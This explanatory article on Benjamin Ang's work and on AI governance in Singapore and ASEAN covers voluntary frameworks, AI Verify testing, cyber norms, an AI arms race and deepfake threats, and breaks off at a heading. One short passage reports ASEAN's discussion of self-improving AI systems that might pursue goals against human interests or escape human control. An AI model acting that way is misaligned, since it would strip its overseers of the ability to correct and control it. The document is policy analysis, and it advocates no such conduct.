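# Benjamin Ang on AI governance in Singapore and Southeast Asia

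## Benjamin Ang and Singapore's voluntary rules for AI

Benjamin Ang is a lawyer and policy researcher in Singapore. He heads the Centre of Excellence for National Security at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University, and oversees its research on AI, quantum technology, space and other emerging technologies. He has written a modest amount, mostly with co-authors, about rules for AI in Singapore, in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and between states. Singapore's own approach, which began in 2019 with voluntary guidance for companies, is the background to all of this work.

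Ang practised law before moving into policy research. His RSIS profile lists commercial litigation, work as IT director and general manager of a large Singapore law firm, an in-house role at a software company, and a senior lectureship in law at a polytechnic, where he specialised in data privacy, digital forensics and computer misuse. His degrees are in law, business and information systems. He understands AI as a lawyer and systems manager, and has no background in machine-learning research.

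He is also Co-Chief Data Officer of AI Singapore, the national programme that builds the country's AI capabilities. He lectures to officers of the Singapore Armed Forces and to officials in the UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship, and in November 2023 he took part in a government consultation on the security of industrial control systems. So he helps shape some of the policy he comments on. None of this shows that these roles have changed his opinions, and his access probably means he knows better than most outside critics what officials can do. Still, his approval of a Singapore government scheme deserves somewhat less weight than his criticism of one, because he has more to lose by criticising.

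### Soft law and binding rules

Singapore chose soft law for AI, meaning guidelines, principles and frameworks that create no legal duty. Binding rules are laws or treaties that create duties, usually with penalties for breach. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the country had no general statute on AI and gave no sign of wanting one soon.

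They give several reasons for the choice. Light rules leave companies room to experiment. They also help a small country that imports much of its technology avoid conflict with the differing American, European and Chinese rules. Because the Singapore government can legislate quickly if something goes wrong, waiting is less risky than it would be with a slower legislature. Existing law also applies alongside soft law, so someone whom an AI system injures can still sue in contract or negligence, and the Personal Data Protection Act still governs how companies use personal data.

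Allen and colleagues are not sure that this will be enough. They write that the absence of strict mechanisms "raises questions about long-term accountability", especially as generative AI spreads. They also point out that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the main guidance documents, both regulates and promotes the digital economy. Manoj Harjani, a colleague of Ang's at RSIS, raised a similar doubt in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in summer 2025. Harjani wrote the article alone, and nothing ties Ang to its views. Harjani thought it unclear whether existing law and voluntary guidelines could deal with the risks of some AI applications, and that people paid too little attention to deliberate attacks on AI systems.

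### The Model AI Governance Framework

The central piece of soft law is the Model AI Governance Framework. IMDA, acting as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), released it at Davos in January 2019 and revised it a year later. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It does not cover a firm that merely updates its office software and gets AI features as a result. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should serve human interests. PDPC turns these into recommendations in four areas.

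A company starts with its internal governance. It decides who is responsible for each stage of an AI project, trains those people, and involves its board. PDPC gives the example of Mastercard, where a council of senior staff reviews any AI project that scores as high-risk, while low-risk projects go straight to development.

Next the company decides how closely a person must supervise the system. PDPC distinguishes three levels. With a human *in* the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. For example, a doctor picks from the diagnoses the AI suggests. With a human *over* the loop, the system runs while a person watches and can take control, as a driver can change the route a navigation system has planned. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it.

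To choose among them, the company places the decision on a two-by-two matrix, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. An online shop that recommends food products scores low on severity because the customer can ignore a bad suggestion, and PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human in the process. Grab, the ride-hailing company, reached the same conclusion for matching drivers to passengers. It makes more than 5,000 matches a minute, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone. DBS Bank also considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose a human over the loop, according to Computer Weekly.

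The matrix is a sensible way to organise the question, but it leaves the hard judgements to the company. PDPC does not define harm, which it expects to vary by sector, or say at what figure a probability becomes high. It also lets companies consider whether human involvement is feasible, and gives high-speed trading as a case where it is not. This is realistic, but it means that a system's speed can become a reason to supervise it less, even where the potential losses are large. IMDA's 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* similarly accepts that continuous oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. PDPC is firmer about safety-critical systems, where it says a person should be able to take over or the system should be able to shut down safely.

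The third area, operations management, covers the data and the model. Companies should know where their data came from, check it for bias, test the model on data it has not seen, and retune it as conditions change. PDPC accepts that doing all of this for every algorithm would cost too much, and tells companies to concentrate on the features that affect people most.

The last area is dealings with users. A company should tell people when it uses AI and explain decisions in terms they can use. PDPC gives the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that they would have been approved with 15% less debt. PDPC also thinks it reasonable to let a human review a fully automated decision that matters to someone. All of this is advice, and companies may adopt the parts they find relevant.

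### What the 2024 edition changed

The 2020 text assumes a company that deploys a model for a particular purpose, such as scoring loans. Generative AI doesn't fit that assumption well, because one firm trains a general model, another builds a product on it, a third hosts it, and the harm may come from any of them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which the AI Verify Foundation wrote with IMDA, therefore covers the whole supply chain rather than a single company. Its nine dimensions are accountability for harm, the data a model may learn from, safe development, incident reporting, outside testing, security, ways to show where content came from, safety research, and the use of AI for the public good.

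On accountability, the Foundation borrows from cloud computing, where the host and the customer each know which security controls they are responsible for. It wants model developers to lead in dividing responsibility for AI in a similar way, and suggests no-fault insurance for cases this division doesn't cover. It also wants developers to publish something like a food label for each model, listing its training data, test results, known risks and intended use. The Foundation says outside testers should check models, and that these testers might eventually be accredited.

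Incident reporting is one area where these voluntary rules remain far from binding law. The Foundation cites the European Union's AI Act as a reference point, under which the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days. But it sets no deadline of its own and leaves open what would count as a severe incident. One passage leans towards harder rules, where the Foundation writes that governments have room to define risk thresholds above which extra oversight would apply to advanced models.

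### AI Verify

Customers and regulators may ask how anyone would know that a company had followed advice of this kind. IMDA and PDPC launched AI Verify in May 2022 as a partial answer. It consists of a testing framework, in the form of a long checklist, and a software toolkit that tests a model and compiles a report. The AI Verify Foundation now looks after both. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and IMDA among its premier members. Some of the companies with the most at stake in AI testing therefore help to steer the tests.

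The checklist covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. Each principle has process checks, which the company answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" means the company has documents to prove it, such as a written policy on what to tell consumers. The version in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks, including 17 on safety and one on explainability.

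The toolkit also has technical tests, but only for three of the principles. The explainability test ranks the inputs that most influenced the model's predictions. The robustness test alters the test data slightly and measures how far accuracy falls. The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups the company chooses, such as men and women.

A company can hold a complete AI Verify report on a model that performed badly. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers an invented company with a mock model that predicts loan defaults. Of 85 process checks, the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The model was right 50% of the time on the original data, no better than chance for a two-way prediction, and 26% of the time on the altered data. The summary page still lists all three technical tests as successfully run. The report includes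 a note on what each weakness might mean and what the company could consider doing.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit defines no ethical standards and has no pass or fail. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an explainer from 2023, adds that a test does not guarantee a system free of risk or bias, and that IMDA deliberately left out thresholds because the technology, its uses and the testing methods were all changing fast. IMDA meant to add thresholds for particular contexts later. The reasoning is fair, since an error rate that is harmless in a shopping app could be disastrous in a hospital, and a premature pass mark would give false comfort. But the drawback is that the company picks the measure, judges the result and decides who sees it.

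The 2023 toolkit also could not test generative AI. In May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation extended the checklist to generative systems, but its *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* still runs fairness, explainability and robustness tests only on traditional models. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on language models with set questions and supports adversarial testing. The Foundation now also accredits testing firms for twelve months at a time. Accreditation is based on a firm's competence in testing, and the assessment does not cover process audits or ongoing monitoring.

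### A hypothetical lender

Suppose a Singapore lender tests a loan model on 2,000 past borrowers whose repayment history it knows, half from group A and half from group B. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model would approve | 600 | 420 |
| Of those approved, defaulted | 60 (10%) | 42 (10%) |
| Model would refuse | 400 | 580 |
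| Of those refused, defaulted | 280 (70%) | 406 (70%) |
| Borrowers who repaid, and whom the model would approve | 540 of 660 (82%) | 378 of 552 (68%) |

The approval rates are 60% and 42%. Whether the report shows a gap depends on what the lender chooses to measure. The specimen report uses the false discovery rate, which here is the share of approved borrowers who default, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of refused borrowers who would have defaulted. Both are identical for the two groups, so the fairness charts would show no difference. If the lender instead measured the share of reliable borrowers the model approves, a gap of about 13 percentage points would appear. Both calculations are correct. Because group B repaid less often in this data, an imperfect model that is equally accurate about its approvals and refusals in both groups will turn away a larger share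 of group B's reliable borrowers.

Now suppose the lender picks the measure that exposes the gap. In the specimen, AI Verify Foundation suggests examining the data for bias, reviewing the model or applying a correction afterwards, but it makes no recommendation if the company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable". AI Verify does not require the lender to change the model, publish the report or tell a refused applicant about it.

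A numerical standard is possible. PDPC's 2020 framework describes pymetrics, a recruitment-technology company that applies a test from American hiring law, under which the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the majority's. The hypothetical lender's ratio is 70%, so it would fail this test, but the test does not bind lenders in Singapore.

Other rules may bind a lender. PDPC warns that following its framework does not amount to compliance with the laws of a particular sector, and finance has an active regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, whose fairness tests for financial firms became part of the AI Verify toolkit in April 2025. An AI Verify report could also matter in a later dispute. The legal blog Data Protection Report notes that AI Verify mandates no tolerance levels but does record how careful a company has been. If a lender saw the gap and did nothing,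 its own report would be evidence against it. That gives the testing some force, but it may also discourage companies from volunteering.

### What Ang has said about these tools

Ang has written very little directly about Singapore's voluntary rules for AI. The publication list on his RSIS profile has no title on AI Verify or the Model AI Governance Framework, so it gives no basis for crediting him with a detailed defence or critique of either.

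Ang's closest work on this subject is a newspaper commentary on government use of AI, *The good, bad and unknowns of letting Singapore's civil servants use ChatGPT* (Ang, Ho and Jayakumar, 2023). He wrote it with Terence Ho and Shashi Jayakumar, and the Singapore outlet Today published it on 1 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Jayakumar then headed the national security centre and Ang was his deputy, according to the RSIS notice of the article (Jayakumar and Ang, 2023). As its title indicates, the commentary covers benefits, risks and open questions.

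A day earlier, the member of parliament Yip Hon Weng had asked which reports civil servants would still write entirely themselves, and how the government would check the accuracy of the rest. *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT* (2023), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), records the exchange. The Model AI Governance Framework does not cover these questions because it addresses the private sector, while internal guidelines cover the government's own use of AI.

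That summer, Weng clarified the government's position in *Public service will manage risks of using AI*. Writing as director of the National AI Office, Weng said that every officer remains responsible for his or her work, and that the service would take extra care with language models that deal with the public. This makes officers responsible for errors but does not provide a way to catch them. Weng added that Pair, the government's own chatbot, had helped to improve the reply. Use of Pair has since grown, and MDDI later said that about 80% of Singapore's 150,000 public officers had used it.

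Most of Ang's later titles on AI are about security rather than office software. They cover a possible AI arms race between states, deepfakes, covert influence campaigns and AI-enabled crime.

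## From rules for cyberspace to rules for AI, up to 2023

Ang came to AI from cybersecurity, where he had worked for several years on the position of small states. These states depend on networks that larger ones can attack, and they have little power to retaliate. Governments have tried to reduce the danger by negotiating cyber norms, mainly at the United Nations. These norms are agreed but non-binding expectations of how states should behave in cyberspace.

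Southeast Asia had more to lose as its digital economy grew. In a May 2018 briefing note, Ang and Michael Raska, who studies military technology at RSIS, cited a forecast that the region's digital economy would reach US$200 billion by 2025 (Raska and Ang, 2018). In a later handbook chapter, *Singapore, ASEAN and international cybersecurity* (2020), Ang wrote that the main obstacle to a common defence is ASEAN members' very unequal technical, legal and policy capacity.

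### Adopting norms without waiting for the great powers

Ang set out his advice to the region in his commentary *Next Steps for Cyber Norms in ASEAN* (2018). In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN had recommended eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful acts against other countries, and should not damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. It should help a state whose infrastructure is under attack, if that state asks. Other norms cover the safety of supply chains and the responsible reporting of software flaws. In 2017 the UN process stalled because the experts could not agree on how to put the norms into practice.

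ASEAN's cybersecurity ministers had just accepted the eleven norms in principle and asked Singapore to propose a way to coordinate the region's work. Ang wanted Singapore to start at once. He believed most cyber conflicts and misunderstandings arise between neighbours, so a regional agreement would be useful even without a global one. Agreeing on one list would also spare ASEAN from arguing over the rival lists that the G7, the Organisation of American States and others were working on.

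He also doubted that the UN would soon produce anything better, because the great powers disagreed about what cyberspace is. The United States, Japan and Singapore treat it as hardware and software. China and Russia also include what people post there, so for them rules for cyberspace also cover speech. Ang thought ASEAN could shape norms to suit its members "instead of waiting for larger states to dictate the rules of the road".

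The UN talks went better than he expected. In March 2021, a new working group open to all 193 member states adopted a consensus report that reaffirmed the eleven norms. A month earlier, Gaurav Keerthi of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had told the group in *Statement by Mr Gaurav Keerthi* (2021) that failure would be a step backwards, "especially for small states like us". States have since agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which RSIS (2026) described in a March commentary.

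Ang's advice still holds despite this misjudgement, because the UN kept the norms he wanted ASEAN to adopt. But ASEAN moved more slowly than he asked. According to The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* (2025), the checklist that turned the norms into practical steps came out in October 2024, six years after his commentary.

### Why a small state might want rules and keep them vague

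Ang returned to the subject in *Small States Learn Different Survival Lessons* (2022), a seven-page article in *The Cyber Defense Review*, an American military journal. According to his RSIS profile, he gave a talk in Seoul in September 2023 on the challenges small states face in imposing consequences for malicious cyber activity. In a separate essay, Peychev (2022) explains that this is difficult because a small state cannot answer a cyberattack with military force, and its economy is too small for its sanctions to hurt. Peychev concludes that it must promote international law and be active in collective security organisations. Collective security is less useful to Southeast Asian states because ASEAN is not a military alliance.

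In *ASEAN Ambiguity on International Law and Norms for Cyberspace* (2022), Ang and his RSIS colleague Eugene Tan explain why ASEAN governments do not want the clearest law they could get. ASEAN has said that international law applies in cyberspace but has never spelt out how. Tan and Ang think comparisons with the European Union are misleading, because ASEAN members have not integrated their laws as EU members have. ASEAN is based on geography and mutual benefit, and its leaders put great weight on non-interference in each other's affairs. They regard sovereignty as sacrosanct but decline to define it, which gives them more flexibility in foreign and domestic policy.

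The definition matters because states disagree about it. Britain has argued that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France regards some intrusions into its systems as violations. A small state can gain by not choosing. Suppose hackers in a large trading partner break into the computers of a small state's port, copy some files and leave. If the small state has declared that every such intrusion violates its sovereignty, it must either accuse its trading partner of breaking the law or publicly ignore its own rule. If it has said only that international law applies, it can complain in private and join a public condemnation later. It also avoids a strict rule that would bind its own intelligence agencies.

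EU Cyber Direct's *Cyber Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* gives two more reasons for caution. ASEAN states lack the technical means to prove who attacked them, so they have refrained from naming culprits. They also try to broker between the Chinese and American approaches to governing cyberspace. This becomes harder as the two sides diverge. HKS Student Policy Review's *The Bifurcation of International Cyber Norms* warns that polarised talks could reduce Singapore's room for manoeuvre.

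Ang's writing from 2018 is consistent with his work with Tan, because ASEAN can state clearly which norms it accepts while leaving open what international law requires in a particular case. A voluntary norm is easier to accept on those terms, but it also restrains an attacker less.

Surachanee Sriyai makes this objection in *The Thai-Cambodian War of Cyber Attrition* (2025), about the cyberattacks that accompanied the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia. Sriyai argues that state-backed attackers exploit strategic ambiguity, and that non-state groups can keep doing economic and social damage after the fighting stops. APLN's *After the Checklist* proposes that willing ASEAN members pool their forensic skills and jointly identify who is responsible for an attack, starting with criminals and proxies. That seems the right place to start, since governments have little diplomatic reason to protect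 a criminal gang. Proof would help less against a major power, because a small state would still have few ways to respond even if it knew exactly who had attacked it.

### The commentary on an AI arms race

In September 2023 RSIS published a bulletin on AI, the *Science, Technology and Security Bulletin*, with Ang's name first among the contributors. He and Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a research fellow on his team, wrote only the introduction, which describes the new series and some webinars on space. RSIS's contents page shows that Aaron Maniam, Simon Chesterman and Shashi Jayakumar wrote the essays on AI, so the essays are not evidence of Ang's views.

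Sagun Trajano and Ang set out their position on international rules for AI in *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023), which The Straits Times published on 8 December and RSIS reissued six days later. They start from a proposal by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

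Sagun Trajano and Ang describe two races. In one, armed forces compete to build the most powerful AI-guided weapons, and they fear that opposing systems will react to each other faster than any person can follow. Sagun Trajano and Ang compare this to "flash crashes", in which automated traders set each other off and prices collapse within minutes. The comparison is good, but the military case is worse because a stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, while no one has the power to halt two armies.

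In the other race, which is commercial, companies hurry to be first to market and release tools without adequate safeguards. Other people then use those tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and abusive images. The paper gives the example of a man in China who sent 4.3 million yuan to a fraudster because a deepfake made him think he was paying a friend. It mentions national rules, including Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, but finds no multilateral ones.

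Sagun Trajano and Ang understand why many people want an AI treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an inspectorate like the IAEA, but they see flaws in the nuclear precedent. The treaty left five states with their weapons, a handful of others never signed, and the world still has more than 12,000 warheads. They think AI could turn out better if governments act before the technology "takes off in a big way", but they see three obstacles. Private companies develop much of the technology, so a treaty between states would have limited effect. Developers are hard to detect because they can work in an ordinary office, whereas a bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants. People can also test AI discreetly, while a nuclear test is conspicuous.

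The warhead count is a poor measure of the treaty, whose main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and most of the fall since then came from decisions in Washington and Moscow. The treaty did fairly well at its main purpose. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. If AI follows the same pattern, a treaty might limit how many states build the most dangerous systems, but the leading states would still decide whether to restrain themselves. That fits the paper's emphasis on the United States and China better than the warhead count does.

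### How far the three obstacles hold

The point about private companies is weaker than it looks, because a treaty binds states, which can then pass laws that bind firms. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must do this, and international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. Sagun Trajano and Ang point to the trouble governments have had with social media companies, which is a fair warning about political will but doesn't show that a treaty cannot be applied to companies.

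Whether anyone can build AI unseen in an office depends on the stage of the work. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so together they need about 11 megawatts before cooling. A site that needs this much power is large and has a large electricity bill, so other governments can find it. They cannot see from outside what the chips are computing, so an inspector would still need access.

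But Meta then let people download the finished model. Its 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, take up roughly 405 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single server with eight of those chips. People can run the model or retrain it for a new purpose in an office. Sagun Trajano and Ang were right that people can easily copy AI software and distribute it, including to rogue states and terrorist groups, and downloadable models already existed when they were writing. Training methods also improve, so a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. Inspectors therefore have their best chance before a developer releases a model or a thief copies it. After that, the commentary's pessimism is largely justified.

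In *Emerging Technologies and National Security* (2024), an essay for RSIS's review of 2023, Ang and Sagun Trajano warned that export restrictions could cut smaller states off from AI models and the chips they run on. They noted that Washington was trying to keep American AI chips from Chinese companies, even through third countries. This gives a reason to doubt their earlier claim, because such a policy makes sense only if advanced AI depends on scarce equipment that governments can trace. Inspectors could perhaps keep account of AI chips as they do of uranium and plutonium. Ang and Trajano don't make this connection in either the commentary or the essay.

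As an example of discreet testing, Sagun Trajano and Ang give a huge anonymous campaign of hate speech and images. This is an odd choice, because a campaign of that size is more a use of AI than a test of it, and many people would notice it even if they could not tell who was behind it. A better example would be a developer trying out a hacking system on a private copy of a company's network. Nothing would leave the building, so no instrument would detect the test the way seismometers detect nuclear explosions.

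### The United States, China and Bletchley

Sagun Trajano and Ang see cooperation between the United States and China as a key factor in avoiding an arms race. They call it improbable as long as policymakers in both countries describe their rivalry as an AI arms race and try to constrain each other. But they use the same phrase in the title of their commentary and throughout it, and repeating it to a wide readership does not help if the description itself makes cooperation harder.

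Presidents Biden and Xi had in fact agreed in November 2023, three weeks before the article appeared, to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to what the commentary asks of the major militaries, but it covers only nuclear weapons and does not address the commercial race.

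The commentary also undersells the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. It gives the number of countries that signed the summit's declaration as 25, but the list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 28 countries and the European Union. The lower number may come from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who spoke of "more than 25 countries" in the government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). That error is small, but Sagun Trajano and Ang also leave out the more important fact that China and the United States both signed. They do ask why China and Russia were missing from a narrower document, the guidelines on secure AI development that Britain, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed later that month.

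The Bletchley Declaration did not refute their pessimism, however. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support a network of safety research, but they set no limit on what anyone may build and created no inspectorate. Countries may take different approaches according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This resembles ASEAN's handling of international law in cyberspace, where governments accept a principle and leave its application open. Of ASEAN's ten members at the time, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines signed.

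### Who could put pressure on the major powers

At the end of the commentary, Sagun Trajano and Ang call on the major powers to do joint research and create international safety standards, and on their militaries to build human control into AI systems. They say companies should test their tools and add safeguards against misuse and accidents. Regulators should hold the companies responsible, and countries will need "ethical guidelines and rules" to do this. That phrase leaves open whether the rules would be binding. Academics, journalists and civil society should raise awareness, and the public should hold governments and companies to account.

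The authors think the powers are unlikely to restrain themselves without outside pressure or the certainty of mutually assured destruction, the knowledge that a nuclear attack would also destroy the attacker. AI offers no such certainty, since a country that pulls ahead may expect to win. That leaves outside pressure, which they hope will come "through diplomacy, trade, and even moral persuasion", though they say little about who would apply it.

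Small states have the most to offer in diplomacy because there are many of them. In Just Security's *Fireside Chat with Singapore's Chief of Cybersecurity David Koh*, Koh defends UN talks open to every country. No more than 25 states at a time used to discuss cyber rules. Koh argues that small states bargain from a very weak position if access depends on size and wealth. Taking part in the talks lets them propose texts and makes it embarrassing for a great power to block one, but it cannot make that power slow down a programme it considers vital.

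Trade is harder to use as pressure because Southeast Asia depends on larger economies more than they depend on it. Ang and Sagun Trajano's essay describes the region's states as exposed to larger economies' decisions about chips, data and models. Singapore, for example, would struggle to threaten credibly to stop buying American chips. It can still write rules with willing partners, and Fulcrum's *Singapore's Trade Agreements Show How Small States Shape Global Legal Norms* describes it as a leading architect of new supply agreements, including one with New Zealand on essential goods. An earlier digital trade agreement between Singapore, New Zealand and Chile, signed in 2020, commits them to try to promote frameworks for responsible AI. China applied to join it in 2021, which shows that an agreement among small states can attract a great power, though perhaps because it requires little of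 its members.

The commentary cites climate change as a success story for moral persuasion, because the public has made demands of senior executives and pushed for net-zero emissions. Many companies did make pledges, but global carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2023, the year the commentary appeared. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is probably a better precedent. Campaigners and middle-sized states pushed it through and stigmatized the weapon well beyond the countries that signed, though the United States, China and Russia stayed out. Such outside pressure can produce agreed language and some embarrassment, and it might sway an undecided government, but on this evidence it would not stop a race that both leaders want to win.

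The commentary has no separate programme for small states. One can infer from Ang's earlier work, though he does not state it there, that they should adopt existing norms as a region without waiting for the great powers, support talks that include everyone, and avoid definitions that force a choice between Washington and Beijing. Two differences between cyber norms and AI weaken this inference. Cyber norms govern what states do, so promises by ASEAN's members cover at least their own conduct. But most of the companies building the strongest AI models are in the United States and China, so an ASEAN norm could affect how people in the region use those models but hardly how the companies train them. Ang's 2018 advice also relied on a finished list of norms that all UN members had already endorsed, and no such list existed for AI in December 2023.

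## ASEAN's voluntary guide and the case for binding safeguards, 2024 to 2025

In February 2024, two months after the arms-race commentary, ASEAN endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The voluntary guide sets out common principles for the region and leaves all present and future national laws in place. Ang's commentaries that year were about deepfakes and covert propaganda. He turned to the region's AI rules in August 2025, in a paper with Trajano.

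### What ASEAN advises

ASEAN wrote the Guide mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, with separate recommendations for governments. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Human-centricity means that AI should benefit people, and ASEAN applies it to lost jobs and to "dark patterns", which are designs that trick users, such as a default setting that shares their data.

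ASEAN relaxes the principles where they would be hard to meet. If nobody can explain how a model reached a decision, the company can instead explain the decision's effects or document that the model gives the same result in the same circumstances. The company also decides whether customers can opt out of an AI service, and it may weigh the cost of running a second system against the risk to customers.

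The practical advice covers the same four areas as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, including the same three levels of human involvement. Three of the six case studies come from Singapore. In one of them, government teams that build products on language models need approval from a central group before they test outside their own team, and again before launch. ASEAN asks less of companies, suggesting an ethics board but accepting that smaller firms may find one too onerous.

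ASEAN recommends that national governments train workers, support start-ups, fund research, educate the public and promote testing tools such as AI Verify. None of these measures is a law on AI, and most would increase its use rather than restrain it. For the region, ASEAN proposed a working group, a collection of case studies and a further guide to generative AI. The working group now exists, and IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance* lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among its partners.

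The Guide has large gaps. It applies to "traditional AI", which makes predictions and recommendations, but it offers little on generative AI beyond a list of six risks. It also covers only "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". That phrase is ambiguous about dual use, so the Guide may or may not cover a face-recognition system that both a shopping centre and an army might buy. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* points out that ASEAN provided no means of enforcement, in keeping with its policy of non-interference.

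### The expansion to generative AI

ASEAN's digital ministers launched the promised supplement in January 2025. The Expanded ASEAN Guide, from ASEAN (2025), has the same nine headings as Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, from accountability to AI for the public good. But ASEAN addressed the guide's recommendations only to ASEAN-level policymakers and expressly left out national policymakers, who are the ones who can pass laws.

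The document is voluntary, and its recommendations are correspondingly mild. On accountability, for example, ASEAN could bring developers, cloud companies, regulators and civil society together to agree on who is responsible for what, and the result might be a voluntary framework.

The advice on language data is probably the most useful part. Models developed in the West have worked poorly in Thai and Vietnamese, so ASEAN proposes a common store of regional data. It cites PhoGPT, which a Vietnamese company trained on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese, and SEA-LION, a family of models from AI Singapore, where Ang is Co-Chief Data Officer.

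ASEAN also discussed what it calls frontier risks. People might use AI to help build biological weapons, and self-improving systems might pursue goals that harm human interests. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that AI at the time could not escape human control, and asked policymakers to keep studying the question. In March 2025 it adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap that runs to 2030, according to Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026).

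### Deepfakes and influence operations

ASEAN's voluntary guide is for organisations that want to use AI responsibly, but Ang's two commentaries of 2024 are about people who deliberately misuse it. He wrote both with Muhammad Faizal, who studies regional security at RSIS.

*Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (Ang and Faizal, July 2024) argued that fake videos of politicians had become a military problem. Earlier fakes of Singapore's leaders had advertised a cryptocurrency scheme. Newer ones showed Lee Hsien Loong, the former prime minister, commenting on international relations, which could mislead foreigners who did not know him. Attackers had also used a Ukrainian news website to show a fake video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender.

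Ang and Faizal's best example is a fake recording that circulated in May 2024, in which President Marcos of the Philippines seemed to order his armed forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. They thought it could have raised tensions to the point of unintended conflict. That seems right, because such a recording could do damage even if it fooled only one commander or foreign ministry for an hour.

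Ang and Faizal conclude that small states need help and must build the necessary relationships years in advance, as Ukraine had with US Cyber Command, Microsoft and independent security researchers. They suggest that Southeast Asian states could consider pacts like the one China and Russia signed in 2015, in which each promised not to attack the other in cyberspace and both advocated "cyber sovereignty". Regular contact under such a pact could also stop a third party from tricking two neighbours into blaming each other.

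They then doubt that such pacts are attainable, because ASEAN is not an alliance and its members are not major cyber powers. The first reason is weak, since states need not be allies to promise not to attack each other, and ASEAN's members renounced force against one another in a binding treaty in 1976. The other half of the Chinese-Russian model, promoting cyber sovereignty, is a bigger obstacle. Ang wrote in 2018 that China and Russia count online speech as part of cyberspace while Singapore does not, so a pact with that aim would make Singapore take a side.

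ASEAN's defence ministers set up the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE) in Singapore to share information on cyber threats. Ang and Faizal wanted defence officials to use the centre and its annual symposium to get to know each other and the technology industry. Their commentary appeared the day before the 2024 symposium. Ang had spoken at the previous one, which his profile lists under the names of both RSIS and Singapore's defence ministry, so he was recommending an institution he had worked with.

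The second commentary came in September, after OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write articles aimed at the American presidential campaign. The company thought the operation was probably Iranian. Ang and Faizal (2024), in *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*, compare generative AI to commercial drones, which gave weaker armed forces cheap air power. They also note that hackers linked to North Korea had used AI tools to identify experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific as potential targets for espionage.

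The drone comparison works better for cost than for effect. A cheap drone can destroy an expensive tank, but an article does nothing unless people read it. The Iranian operation shows that propaganda had become cheap to produce, but not that it persuaded anyone. OpenAI reported that most of the operation's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, which Ang and Faizal leave out.

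Ang and Faizal propose sharing more information, including through ACICE's platform for exchanging data on malware. In a case like the Marcos recording, Manila could send its neighbours the file, a list of the accounts that spread it and a denial within hours. They acknowledge that defence ministries guard such information closely. ASEAN's defence ministries can also share only what they know, and foreign companies with no general duty to pass on evidence hold much of it. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, exposed the Iranian operation voluntarily.

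Ang and Faizal do not ask for such a duty. They mention that Singapore's digital minister was considering labels for AI content and a temporary ban on deepfakes around elections, but take no position on either. ASEAN gave the subject more attention afterwards. Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) reports that the defence ministers discussed the risks of military AI in February 2025. In the same article, Faizal, speaking without Ang, wanted Malaysia and the Philippines to keep the subject on the agenda.

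### Consulting people before making rules

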